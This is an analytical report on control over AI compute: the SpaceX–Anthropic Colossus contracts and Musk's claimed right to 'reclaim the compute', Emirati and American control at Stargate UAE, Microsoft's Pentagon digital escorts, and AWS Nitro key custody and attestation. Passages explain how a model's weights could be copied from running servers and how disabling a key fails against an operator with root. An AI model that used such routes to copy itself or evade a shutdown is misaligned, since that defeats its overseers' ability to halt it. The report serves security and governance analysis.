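IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) points out that the $120.5 billion is a ceiling. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, the last agreement would end by about the end of June 2027. Its firm commitment from December onwards is therefore seven months at the full rate, or about $22 billion, which is less than a fifth of the ceiling. SpaceX's commitment to supply the computers is just as short.

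The notice clause is also why SpaceX has not filed the contracts publicly. A company must normally file a contract on which its business substantially depends, and in May the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales, asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing these. SpaceX's lawyers replied that it did not depend on Anthropic in this way, because either side could leave on 90 days' notice and SpaceX could "easily" redeploy the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. That argument has since become weaker. In the third quarter a single unnamed customer, which Bloomberg later identified as Anthropic, supplied about $5 billion, or 34.5%, of SpaceX's revenue, up from 19.5% in the second quarter.

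### The right to "reclaim the compute"

On the day of the announcement, Musk explained on X that he was willing to supply a rival because he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff and was impressed by their efforts to make Claude good for humanity. He added that SpaceX would be entitled to "reclaim the compute" if Claude did anything to "harm humanity".

No filed term that Willison or Cape Fear Advisors quotes from either company supports the condition Musk described. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, noted that the condition was missing from the press release and that it was unclear whether the contract included it. The contract may include it in more ordinary terms. Cloud companies commonly reserve the right to suspend customers who break their rules, as CoreWeave does in its standard terms, and a rule against harmful use could be worded broadly enough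 to cover it.

Neither company has published a definition of harm or named anyone to judge it. "Harm humanity" might mean a catastrophe or a single hacker's misuse of Claude. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumes that Musk would decide, and calls this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public purpose as developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This legal commitment binds Anthropic's directors but gives them no say over what SpaceX considers harmful.

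Musk's opinion of Anthropic has also changed a lot without any known change in the company's conduct. In February he called it "evil". In July, when an X user remarked that he could "kill" Anthropic, he replied that it was the leader in AI and that he would never cut it off "in a way that hurt them badly", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). eWeek's *Elon Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It AI Leader* reports that he gave as examples of his fairness to competitors that Tesla opened its patents and charging network to other carmakers and that SpaceX launches rival satellites at its usual prices. The examples are some evidence in his favour, since a launch customer also depends on a company that competes with it. But the July promise is a post on X, and its wording doesn't rule out a withdrawal that does Anthropic less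 serious harm.

Under the 90-day clause, SpaceX can leave without giving a reason once the initial periods end, so the right to reclaim in cases of harm would matter only if it let SpaceX act sooner. Ninety days is far too long to wait if Claude is doing something dangerous. But an immediate shutdown at Colossus would be a poor safety measure, because Claude would continue to run at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and SpaceX has no known power over those copies. The right would be more effective as commercial pressure on Anthropic than as a way to stop a harmful model.

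### A right to withdraw and the means to do it

SpaceX's contractual right to shut off Anthropic's servers, or its lack of one, mainly affects what happens after a shutdown. If SpaceX cut off the servers this month with no right to do so, Claude would stop on those machines at once. Anthropic could sue for damages or ask a court to order SpaceX to restore the service, but meanwhile the machines would be off or running something else. If a valid harm clause allowed the shutdown, the servers would be just as unavailable, and SpaceX might owe nothing.

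SpaceX almost certainly has the physical means to cut the power. It owns the GPUs, and Roytburg's account of the deal's profits includes electricity and site staff among SpaceX's costs, which suggests that SpaceX also runs the plant. No public term of the deal gives Anthropic a way to stop SpaceX from cutting the power.

The published terms don't specify who has root on the servers or who controls their management controllers. SpaceX calls the contracts "Cloud Services Agreements", which hints that it controls the lower layers, as cloud providers typically do. If the arrangement resembles Oracle's bare metal service, Anthropic has root, but SpaceX controls the management controllers and could switch off chosen servers and reinstall them for Grok. If Anthropic negotiated control of the management controllers too, SpaceX would have to use less selective methods, such as cutting the building's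 power or network connection.

SpaceX could halt Claude at Colossus in either case, so the missing detail matters mainly for secrecy. A competitor that controls the firmware on Claude's servers might be able to copy the model's weights, unless Anthropic has encrypted them in a way that SpaceX cannot undo. It would also be useful to know whether SpaceX's technicians may open Anthropic's racks, and whether the servers that run Claude in Colossus 2 share a network with those that train Grok.

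As at Abilene, neither company could restart the model there without the other. But SpaceX, unlike Crusoe, could use the building without Claude by running its own models on the same chips, as it told the SEC. A landlord that only rents out space loses income while the machines are idle, whereas SpaceX might gain computing power for a competing product.

### What a sudden withdrawal would stop

Claude would survive the loss of Colossus. Anthropic trains and runs it on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs as well as on NVIDIA's GPUs. In May it listed agreements for:

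- up to 5 gigawatts (GW) from Amazon, with nearly 1 GW of new capacity due by the end of 2026
- 5 GW from Google and the chip designer Broadcom, starting in 2027
- $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's cloud
- $50 billion of American data centres with the infrastructure company Fluidstack.

Anthropic also had an earlier deal with Google, reportedly for up to a million chips and more than a gigawatt of capacity. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, counts it among the company's two largest deals.

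To spread Claude over these suppliers, Anthropic built its own orchestration layer, which decides what work runs on which type of chip. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that this took years of investment. Software written for one company's chips has to be adapted to run on another's, so a lab that had only used NVIDIA's GPUs could not move to Trainium quickly. Anthropic already has working versions for each type of chip, and because it owns the software that distributes the work, it does not need SpaceX's cooperation to send requests elsewhere.

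If SpaceX cut off Colossus without warning, requests in progress there would presumably fail first. Anthropic's software would then send new requests to the remaining sites, as long as those had room. With less capacity available, some customers would face slower answers or lower limits. Subscribers would probably notice soonest, because Anthropic rented Colossus 1 largely for them. When the deal began, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, for paid plans, stopped reducing limits at peak hours for individual subscribers, and raised the limits for developers who use its Opus models. It might have to reverse all of these changes. Training would suffer less directly, although Anthropic might move chips from training to inference to keep serving customers.

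The shortfall would now be much larger than in May. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, according to Forlini, or about $1.9 billion a month. The SpaceX agreements are due to cost $3.1 billion a month from December. Even if Anthropic has since doubled its spending with every other supplier, SpaceX would account for about 45% of its monthly bill. Spending is an imperfect measure of computing power, because suppliers charge different prices and some of Anthropic's contracts have yet to start, but a supplier of that size would be very hard to replace in a day, or probably even in 90 days.

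### How dangerous is the dependence?

Andrew Moore, who used to run Google Cloud's AI business, told Roytburg that whoever controls the data centre controls the application of AI. That overstates SpaceX's power at Colossus, where it can halt Claude but has no known way to direct it. Moore's worry is still reasonable. The investor Gene Munster gave the deal an 80% chance of lasting two years and attributed the remaining risk mostly to Musk, who has a record of changing his mind. Around the time of the deal, Willison notes, SpaceX's lab gave developers less than two weeks' notice that it was retiring several Grok models. Those developers had no multibillion-dollar contract, so their treatment is only a limited guide to how SpaceX would treat Anthropic.

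The more likely threat is that SpaceX takes the computers back for its own use. Musk said in May that SpaceX would give Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp", but that it might need the computers back if compute became "super tight". He would only have to give notice, without invoking harm to humanity. SpaceX would most want its chips back when everyone else was short of them too, so Anthropic would struggle to find others.

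SpaceX has a strong financial reason to avoid a sudden break with Anthropic. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the two tenants' share of SpaceX's income at more than half, which is probably a little high. According to *Anthropic要跑？* (凤凰网, 2026), an article on a Chinese news site, SpaceX's whole AI division earned $7.56 billion in the third quarter, or 52% of the company's revenue. That figure presumably includes sales of Grok. But the rent is plainly too large to give up lightly. The same article argues that SpaceX is also adding computers faster than it needs them itself, so it must keep attracting large tenants. Cutting one off without warning would frighten the others, including Google.

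This restraint protects Anthropic better against a sudden cut-off than against an orderly exit. 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租算力* (2026) covers a November rumour, which Anthropic has not confirmed, that Anthropic itself would stop renting from SpaceX after the middle of 2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be happy to take the capacity back, though he expected the opposite to happen. The rumoured date is close to the earliest at which Anthropic could leave both agreements, so it may simply come from a reading of the contract.

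In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes says Anthropic's many suppliers give it more room for error than a smaller lab has, but he distinguishes capacity under contract from capacity that has power and permits. The 5 GW from Google and Broadcom only begins to arrive in 2027, the year SpaceX becomes free to leave. If those sites are late, Anthropic could have contracts with several suppliers and still be short of working machines.

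The other large suppliers are rivals too. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about its business that would help them compete. Forlini quotes this warning in connection with those three, not SpaceX, but it applies to SpaceX at least as well. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic and buy its models, so they have more reasons to keep Anthropic running.

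Anthropic has responded with a programme called Anthropic Direct. It began signing leases under the programme around the end of September 2026, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. Forlini describes this as Anthropic setting up its own data centres, but its partners will find the land and power and manage the buildings. Anthropic would depend less on competitors but would still need another company to keep the electricity on.

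## Stargate UAE and the Pentagon's cloud: buildings in one country, administrators in another

SpaceX and Anthropic at least answer to the same courts, but at Stargate UAE, a data centre in Abu Dhabi, the landlord is Emirati and the companies due to run the computers are American. The US government accepted this in 2025, reasoning that who holds the control plane matters more than who owns the plant. In an older arrangement at the Pentagon, the servers were in the United States, but some of the engineers who maintained them were in China.

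### Who does what in Abu Dhabi

Stargate UAE is a planned 1 GW cluster, the first phase of a 5 GW campus. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project, and its subsidiary Khazna is putting up the buildings. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. The landlord therefore has much closer ties to the state than Crusoe, the landlord at Abilene, does.

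According to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*, G42 said that it would pay for the buildings and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate the data centre. "Operate" could mean running the cooling or running the computers, and the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) doesn't clarify which. It describes a campus that G42 will build and operate "in partnership" with US companies, but it also quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that American companies will operate the data centres. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* calls Khazna G42's colocation arm, which suggests that Khazna will run the physical plant. The most likely division of work is therefore similar to Abilene's, with Khazna in Crusoe's place.

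Ownership of the chips is less clear. SemiAnalysis reported that the 2025 deal let the UAE import 500,000 of NVIDIA's best chips a year, with 20% for G42 and the rest for American companies. Oracle owns the chips at Abilene and is the most likely owner here too. If G42, the landlord, bought them instead and Oracle only administered them, G42 would have a much stronger legal claim to them in a dispute.

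By early December 2026 the campus had two finished buildings, enough for its first 200 MW, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* had forecast 500 MW for 2026. The buildings were only entering commissioning, so they were probably not serving customers yet. The division of work between G42 and the Americans is therefore still a plan, which nobody outside the project has seen in practice.

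### From an American operator to a list of approved buyers

Lutnick stated the original condition in a post on X quoted by The National (2025). The US would authorise an advanced data centre in the UAE only if it worked with data-centre operators and cloud companies that the US government had approved, such as Google, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and AWS. The Commerce Department added that the campus's computing was reserved for the largest American cloud companies and other approved providers, and that the two governments would tighten checks on customers.

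The American worry was that China would benefit from the chips, either because somebody shipped them out of the country or because a Chinese company rented them remotely. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, thought smuggling was easy to police because AI servers are bulky and inspectors could check that they were still there. Those inspections would not reveal remote use, since the servers stay where they are. But a remote customer needs an account, and the holder of the control plane issues the accounts. If that holder is an American company, Washington can regulate the customers through a business within easy reach of US law, even though a foreign company owns the building. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* says Washington would also benefit from having the Gulf's AI infrastructure depend on American rather than Chinese technology.

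The first export licence fitted this reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*, relaying a Bloomberg report, said American companies would operate all the chips and none would go to G42.

With the next approval, in November 2025, the US Commerce Department accepted a supervised Emirati operator in place of an American one, letting G42 itself buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made this conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them. Some of them can be inferred from G42's Regulated Technology Environment, a set of rules for running American chips that G42 says it developed under the guidance of both governments. The rules include physical and digital access controls, staff screening and continuous monitoring.

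In July 2026 the US government dropped the licence requirement as well. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) exempts UAE government agencies, G42, its cloud business Core42 and eight American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft. The chips' recipient and all their end users must be on the approved list. The rule limits who may have the hardware but does not require an American company to administer it. The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless the US government renews them or the two become American companies.

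Some restrictions on China remain. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that an exporter still needs a licence to supply chips to a company headquartered in China. The same applies if the chips will train models on such a company's behalf for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Neither restriction would apparently apply to a Chinese business that rented G42's computers for ordinary commercial work. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that the old licences had limited remote access from China, and that these limits ended with the licences.

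The American role at Stargate UAE now appears to depend on the partners' contracts and the 2025 agreement between the governments. A company on the list could receive chips there without handing the control plane to anyone.

### What the host state could do

The UAE has strong reasons to stay on good terms with its American partners and shows no sign of planning to act against them. But an operator condition is of little use unless it still works after relations break down. The outcomes below are inferences that assume Khazna runs the plant and the American operator keeps its most powerful credentials outside the UAE.

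| Emirati action | Effect on the models | What the American operator could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power or cooling | They stop | Send users to sites in other countries |
| Cut the network cables | They stay loaded, but users and remote administrators lose contact | Refuse new credentials and decryption keys |
| Seize the building | Depends on whether the servers stay on and connected | Switch servers off and disable keys while the connection lasts |
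| Order local staff to cooperate | Depends on what the staff have permission to do | Revoke their permissions |

The outcome of a seizure would depend heavily on whether the operator could act before its connection was cut. With an hour's warning, it could delete the weights from the site and shut down the servers. If soldiers cut the cables first, the operator couldn't halt anything, and the servers would keep running whatever they had already loaded, leaving the Emirati authorities with a running model that they couldn't log in to.

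They might still be able to use the chips. Engineers with physical access can often reinstall a server's software from scratch unless its firmware prevents this, and Core42 already runs large numbers of accelerators. But the state could end up with a working cluster and no OpenAI model to run on it, and it could expect no more chips, spare parts or support from American suppliers. A country that wants a steady supply of new chips would lose more than it gained.

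Copying the weights would be harder, but a remote operator could do least to prevent it. Encryption protects a model on a stolen disk, but a running model also has a copy in the accelerators' memory, which is open to physical attack. Confidential computing makes such an attack harder, but a capable government with unlimited time in the building would still have a better chance than any hacker working through the network.

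Pressure on staff would be quieter than a seizure. Technicians have to replace failed cables and disks on site, and they live under Emirati law. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI talent was educated in the country, so many of these specialists presumably need residence permits, which the state can withdraw. The operator can limit what a frightened employee could give away by keeping local permissions narrow and requiring a colleague abroad to approve sensitive commands. Neither measure would help if the state expelled the technicians, because the cluster would then gradually lose servers as parts failed.

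Even a friendly government might restrict the campus's electricity. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reported that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. In a serious shortage, officials would have to choose between supplying the campus and supplying everyone else in the country.

### What the operator could do from abroad

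While the network connection works, an American administrator in the United States could do most of what Oracle can do at Abilene, including switching off servers. The UAE could prevent this only by cutting the connection, which would also cut off the model's users. If either side stopped the service, both would have to cooperate to restart it.

Building the data centre at home means the UAE does not depend on a landlord abroad, but administrators abroad could still cut off the service. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the finished cluster will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. If they come to rely on it, a decision in the United States could interrupt the work of the whole government.

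Emirati leaders have so far fought mainly over chip supply. According to Just Security, G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, and only a "first batch" of its approved 35,000 had arrived before the July rule. Abu Dhabi had lobbied for easier access for years, and the rule speeds up deliveries until at least April 2027. An American company would find it much harder to remotely switch off chips that G42 both owns and administers, which is presumably one reason G42 wants its own share alongside Stargate.

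Emirati officials have also tried to turn the same idea into a product for other governments. Computer Weekly describes their proposal for "digital embassies", which would give a country legal control over its data and systems on servers abroad. Core42's Greenshield software would enforce that country's rules on who may log in and how they may handle data. A government that used it would be betting, as Washington did in 2025, that control over access can make up for a foreign location. It would also rely on Core42's software to enforce its rules, and the owner of the building could still cut the power.

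Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, said that the UAE's help in the war with Iran did not prove it could keep a data centre secure, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*. Just Security warns that the theft of model weights has become a greater danger because the US government has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf than it had under the licences. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, maintains that the new rule will strengthen AI security and has called some of the commentary inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

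Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company with mostly American investors. That would answer part of the criticism, because US regulators would have more authority over its managers and records, but the buildings, power supply and technicians would still be in Abu Dhabi.

### The war with Iran

The most serious attack on data centres in the UAE so far came from Iran, not from the host or the operator. Iranian strikes in March 2026 damaged two AWS data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and AWS's services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. AWS controlled its own software but could not use it to keep damaged buildings running. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential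 target, with a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans for the campus. The first phase would continue with extra protection, but the rest would probably be spread over several sites. Officials were considering underground halls, air defences and backup cooling, and might put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details.

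A network of smaller sites would be harder for Iran to destroy, but it would give OpenAI and Oracle little extra protection against the Emirati government, which would have authority over every site. The companies would need spare capacity in another country to guard against that risk, and the UAE's own agencies might not want their data to go there.

### The Pentagon's digital escorts

In July 2025 the investigative news organisation ProPublica published *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers*, by Renee Dudley. She reported that for nearly a decade Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The data was unclassified but included material that directly supported military operations.

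The department's rules did not let foreign engineers handle such data themselves. Microsoft had a global workforce and wanted to keep using it, so it put an American between the engineer and the machine. These *digital escorts* were US citizens with security clearances, and many worked for a contractor. A typical job went like this:

1. An engineer in China filed a support ticket, for example to change a firewall or fix a bug.
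2. An escort in the United States picked up the ticket, and the two met on a video call.
3. The engineer briefly described the job and sent the escort the commands.
4. The escort pasted the commands into the government's system.

The engineer had no login, and the escort had formal authority to refuse any command or end the session, but escorts often knew far less about the software than the engineers they supervised. Some were former soldiers with little coding experience. The contractor had hired them mainly for their security clearances and paid them not much more than the minimum wage. One escort told ProPublica that they trust the engineers not to be malicious but "really can't tell".

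The escorts' power to refuse commands was of little use because they didn't know which ones to refuse. Refusing every unfamiliar command would have halted maintenance, so in practice they had to approve nearly everything. Reading the commands carefully wouldn't always have helped, because a single line can start a program thousands of lines long. A former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system pointed out that a file whose name suggested routine repairs could do something quite different. In effect, an engineer with no access could direct a server through the escort who typed the commands.

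The arrangement was safer than giving the engineers passwords, because they could not browse the systems unobserved and an investigator could in principle trace a command to a ticket and a named escort. Microsoft said that its global staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, that escorts were trained to protect sensitive data, and that it checked requests through an internal review. ProPublica did not report any proven case of sabotage or theft by the engineers, but this is only mildly reassuring, because escorts who couldn't recognise a malicious command were also unlikely to notice one afterwards.

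The engineers' location mattered because Chinese law gives officials broad powers to require help from citizens and companies, and an engineer in China would find it hard to refuse. Emirati authorities could put the same kind of pressure on a technician in Abu Dhabi, though the technician can reach the hardware rather than the software.

#### What Microsoft and the Pentagon changed

Microsoft announced within days that no China-based engineering teams would provide technical help for the Defense Department's cloud. The statement did not rule out escorted engineers in other countries. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a review and in August 2025 declared that the use of Chinese nationals on the department's cloud had ended. He also sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern, demanded an outside audit of the programme and ordered a separate investigation into whether the engineers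 had left anything harmful in the code.

ProPublica reported in a follow-up that Microsoft's security plan for the department, submitted earlier that year, mentioned escorted access but not engineers in China. An official could therefore have approved the plan without knowing whom the escorts were escorting. In September the Pentagon barred cloud suppliers from using staff in China on its systems and told them to keep detailed records of maintenance by other foreign engineers. A defence law signed in December 2025 codified the ban on access from China and other adversary countries.

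These changes address the engineers' location more directly than the escorts' lack of expertise. An engineer in an allied country is less likely than one in China to be under orders from a hostile government, but an escort who cannot read scripts still cannot check that engineer's work. Better records help investigators after an incident. To stop a bad command before it runs, a supplier would need reviewers who understand the code, or a system that tests each change on a copy of the servers first.

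### Location as a measure of control

Emirati officials could halt the servers in Abu Dhabi but would struggle to direct them. The engineers in China, by contrast, could write commands that the Pentagon's servers carried out, but they could not keep their access once Microsoft decided to end it. A data centre's location helps identify who could stop its machines by force or steal them, but it is a poor guide to who controls what the machines do.

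Requiring an American operator has a similar weakness. Lutnick named Microsoft as an example of a suitable operator in May 2025, two months before ProPublica's report, and the company is on the approved list of July 2026. An American company could satisfy Lutnick's condition in Abu Dhabi while engineers in a third country wrote the commands and somebody in Texas pasted them in. To prevent this, the US government would have to specify where the people who write privileged commands may work, and require that whoever approves those commands can understand them. Neither Lutnick's condition nor the July 2026 rule does so.

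## AWS Nitro and confidential computing: who can read the data and who holds the keys

The Pentagon's digital escorts could paste an engineer's commands into a server because somebody had an administrator login. AWS tries to eliminate that kind of access from its cloud. Its Nitro system, the platform for the virtual servers it has launched since the start of 2018, gives AWS staff no way to log in to the machines that run customers' work, though they can still switch those machines off.

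### How Nitro keeps administrators out

On a typical cloud server, the hypervisor runs on the same processors as customers' programs, and an administrator who logs in to the hypervisor can read a virtual server's memory. AWS moved most of the hypervisor's jobs to separate hardware. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, small computers called Nitro Cards handle the server's network traffic, storage and management. They sit in the same case as the main board but have their own chips and firmware. The main card, the Nitro Controller, is the only link between the server and AWS's control plane.

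The remaining hypervisor divides memory and processors among customers. It has no network connection, no general file system and no command line. It waits for instructions from the controller and never initiates communication. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that if the hypervisor tried to do so, it would indicate a fault or a break-in and set off an alarm.

A third component, the Nitro Security Chip, holds the main processors in reset until the controller has checked their firmware. The chip also prevents customers who rent a whole bare-metal server from rewriting that firmware. Oracle lets its bare-metal customers rewrite firmware and cleans it after they leave.

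AWS staff maintain the servers by sending commands from a fixed list. The system checks each sender's permissions and logs each command, and none of the commands gives access to customer data. AWS acknowledges a drawback of this design, which is that its engineers cannot investigate a rare fault on the server where it occurs. They have to work with the customer to reproduce it on separate test hardware.

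The main weakness is that AWS writes and signs the software that enforces these limits. It can replace the cards' firmware and the hypervisor while customers' machines are running, with almost no noticeable effect on those machines. AWS employees today have no command for reading a customer's memory, but the company could presumably create one.

### What NCC Group checked

In late 2022 AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review Nitro. Redford and Kuan (2023) assessed seven claims by AWS in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French version of NCC's report. AWS claims that its staff cannot log in to the underlying servers or read encrypted disks or encrypted network traffic, and that no administrative command can reach customer content. It also claims that every command needs authorisation and is logged, and that the servers run only tested,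 signed software. NCC endorsed all seven claims. In AWS's announcement of the result, *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, Liguori quotes NCC's finding of "no gaps" in the design that would compromise them.

NCC's reviewers spent several weeks talking to senior Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, and read AWS's internal documents. They did no hands-on testing and did not examine in depth how AWS had built any component. The hypervisor, the cards, their firmware and physical security were outside the scope. NCC therefore could not confirm that the real system matched the design it had been shown. It also gave no assurance about later changes, whether AWS made them by choice or under compulsion.

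The review is good evidence that AWS designed Nitro so that a curious or corrupt employee could not read customers' data. It is much weaker evidence that the finished system has no exploitable flaws, and it does not cover what AWS could do under a court order. The reviewers' argument that AWS has no commercial reason to give its staff access to customers' data is plausible, but a government order could override commercial incentives.

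In 2026 AWS addressed part of the gap between design and finished code. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi describes a small part of the hypervisor that controls all access to customers' memory. AWS proved mathematically that this component prevents unauthorised reading or alteration of a virtual machine's private data. Mulligan, Mure and colleagues note in their account of the work that testing alone could not establish this, because it cannot cover every path through the code. The computer-checked proof runs to 330,000 lines, according to *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026).

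The proof assumes that the hardware and the compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, work correctly. So far it covers only the operations for starting, running and removing a virtual machine. AWS launched the engine on servers with its own Graviton5 processor, so the proof doesn't cover servers with Intel or AMD processors. AWS plans to let outsiders inspect the source code and the proofs.

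### Stopping a machine without reading it

The Nitro Controller can start, stop or reset a server. On a bare-metal server, which has no hypervisor, it does this through the security chip and a private connection to the server's management controller, so a customer with root access cannot block the command. An electrician can also stop the server by cutting its power supply, which the Nitro Cards share.

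AWS limits the damage a single employee could do by including quotas in staff permissions on how many resources a person can affect in a given period. Redford and Kuan say the worst a malicious operator could do is comparable to a small hardware failure. If a model were running on 1,000 AWS servers, one rogue employee could probably stop some of them before reaching the quota. AWS itself could stop many more by changing the quota or suspending the customer's account.

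AWS's standard customer agreement (AWS, 2026) gives it wide grounds to cut off a customer. AWS can suspend a customer immediately upon notice if the customer's use poses a security risk, could expose AWS or a third party to liability, or materially breaches the agreement. It can also terminate the agreement immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities", so an official's request could be enough. The agreement is stricter about data, requiring a legal obligation or a binding order before AWS discloses a customer's content to a government.

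When AWS ends the agreement for convenience, it must give at least 30 days' notice and then leave the customer's content in place for another 30 days. Neither period applies when AWS terminates at a government's request. A customer whose only copy of a model was on AWS could therefore lose the model. A large AI lab's own contract with AWS may protect it better.

Confidential computing, the hardware protection for data in use, does not reduce AWS's power to halt a server either. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, by Reshetova and Bilbao, describes what Linux developers expect from Intel's and AMD's versions. The company running the server can still deny a protected machine processor time, memory or network access at any time. The developers exclude this from their list of threats because the technology protects only the secrecy and integrity of the data.

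### From encrypted storage to the accelerator

The path of a model's weights shows where encryption protects them and where it stops. Suppose a model operator keeps the weights on an encrypted AWS disk. A *data key* encrypts the disk's contents, and a *main key* encrypts the data key. The main key stays inside a *hardware security module* (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. AWS's *Putting the pieces together* describes what happens when the operator attaches the disk to a running server:

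1. The operator sends the request, and AWS checks that the sender has permission to attach the disk.
2. AWS's storage system sends the encrypted data key to the key service, along with a public key belonging to that server's Nitro hardware. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only that hardware can decrypt it.
3. The key service checks that the customer has recently authorised use of the main key. It then decrypts the data key, encrypts it again for that one server and sends it there.
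4. A Nitro Card decrypts the data key and holds it in temporary memory for as long as the disk is attached.
5. The card presents the disk to the server and decrypts its contents as the server reads them.

The model operator's software then reads the weights into the server's main memory and copies them to the accelerators' memory. On an ordinary GPU server, the weights are unencrypted there because the accelerators have to calculate with the actual numbers. Anyone with root access to the virtual server could copy them. On Nitro, that would normally mean the model operator's administrators and any intruder who had taken over one of their accounts.

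The operator can add its own layer of encryption inside the operating system, so the Nitro Card never handles readable weights. This protects the weights from a flaw in the card, but the server must still decrypt them before the model can run.

### Who holds the main key

Whoever controls the main key decides whether the data key can be decrypted the next time. AWS offers several arrangements:

| Arrangement | Location of the main key | Who can refuse a decryption |
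|---|---|---|
| Provider-held | AWS's HSMs | AWS |
| Customer-held | AWS's HSMs, under the customer's account | The customer, or AWS by withholding the service |
| Externally held | An HSM that the customer runs outside AWS's data centres | The customer without AWS's help, or AWS by withholding the service |

AWS says that nobody, not even its operators, can view or export a key held in AWS's own HSMs. It describes the account that creates a customer-managed key as the key's sole owner. But the customer sends its instructions through AWS's control plane, so if AWS locked the customer out of its account, the customer might no longer be able to disable the key.

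An external key avoids that problem. AWS forwards each request to software the customer provides, which passes it to the customer's HSM. AWS says it cannot create, view, manage or delete the keys there. According to AWS's *Custom key stores*, the customer can refuse or halt an operation without involving AWS. It could disconnect its HSM, for example.

This arrangement is slower and less reliable, because each decryption of a data key depends on a machine elsewhere. If that machine fails, the customer's servers cannot attach their encrypted disks until somebody repairs it.

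### After somebody disables the key

Disabling the main key stops servers from attaching the disk but does not affect servers that have already attached it. AWS says that disconnecting an external key store has the same delayed effect.

If the key holder disables the key for a running model, the model shuts down slowly. Suppose it runs on 1,000 servers, and 1% of the remaining servers (an invented figure) fail each day and can't be replaced without the key. After one day 990 servers would still be answering questions, after 30 days about 740, and after 69 days about half. The operator would notice sooner that it could not add servers to meet a rise in demand.

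Even this assumes that the operator does nothing. An administrator with root on a running server could copy the weights from memory to a new disk encrypted under a different key, then load replacement servers from it. Disabling the key is therefore a weak measure against a model operator determined to continue. It works better against a cloud company or a thief that has the encrypted disk but cannot log in to the running servers.

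If the key holder and the cluster operator want to halt the model together, the key holder should disable the key before the operator stops the servers. Otherwise, orchestration software may load the model on other servers while the key still works.

Fast local disks inside the server are encrypted with separate keys that exist only in the server's own hardware. AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2* says that stopping the virtual server permanently destroys these keys. An operator that keeps a working copy of the weights on these disks for quicker loading must therefore fetch the weights again from remote storage after each stop. A brief interruption by AWS could become a long one if the main key for the remote copy was no longer usable.

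### Releasing the key only to approved software

Ordinary permissions for a key depend on who requests it. Attestation lets the key service also check which software is making the request. The model operator calculates a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software, and writes it into the rules for the key. When a server requests decryption, its hardware supplies a signed statement containing the hash of the software the server has started. An example policy from AWS allows decryption only if the hash matches and the request comes from an approved account role.

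If both match, the service encrypts its reply with a public key from the attestation, as AWS explains. Only the approved machine can then read the reply.

AWS first offered this for *enclaves*, isolated compartments inside a virtual server with no permanent storage or remote login. Enclaves cannot use accelerators, so they are of little use for running a large model. AWS's *Condition keys for NitroTPM* describes similar rules for whole virtual servers, which can use accelerators.

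A company can also use attestation to exclude its own administrators. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* recommends building a system image that gives them no access to the running server. Attestation then shows that the server started from that image. If the key's rules allow only servers started from this image to use it, an AI lab's engineers could run a model without being able to log in and copy its weights.

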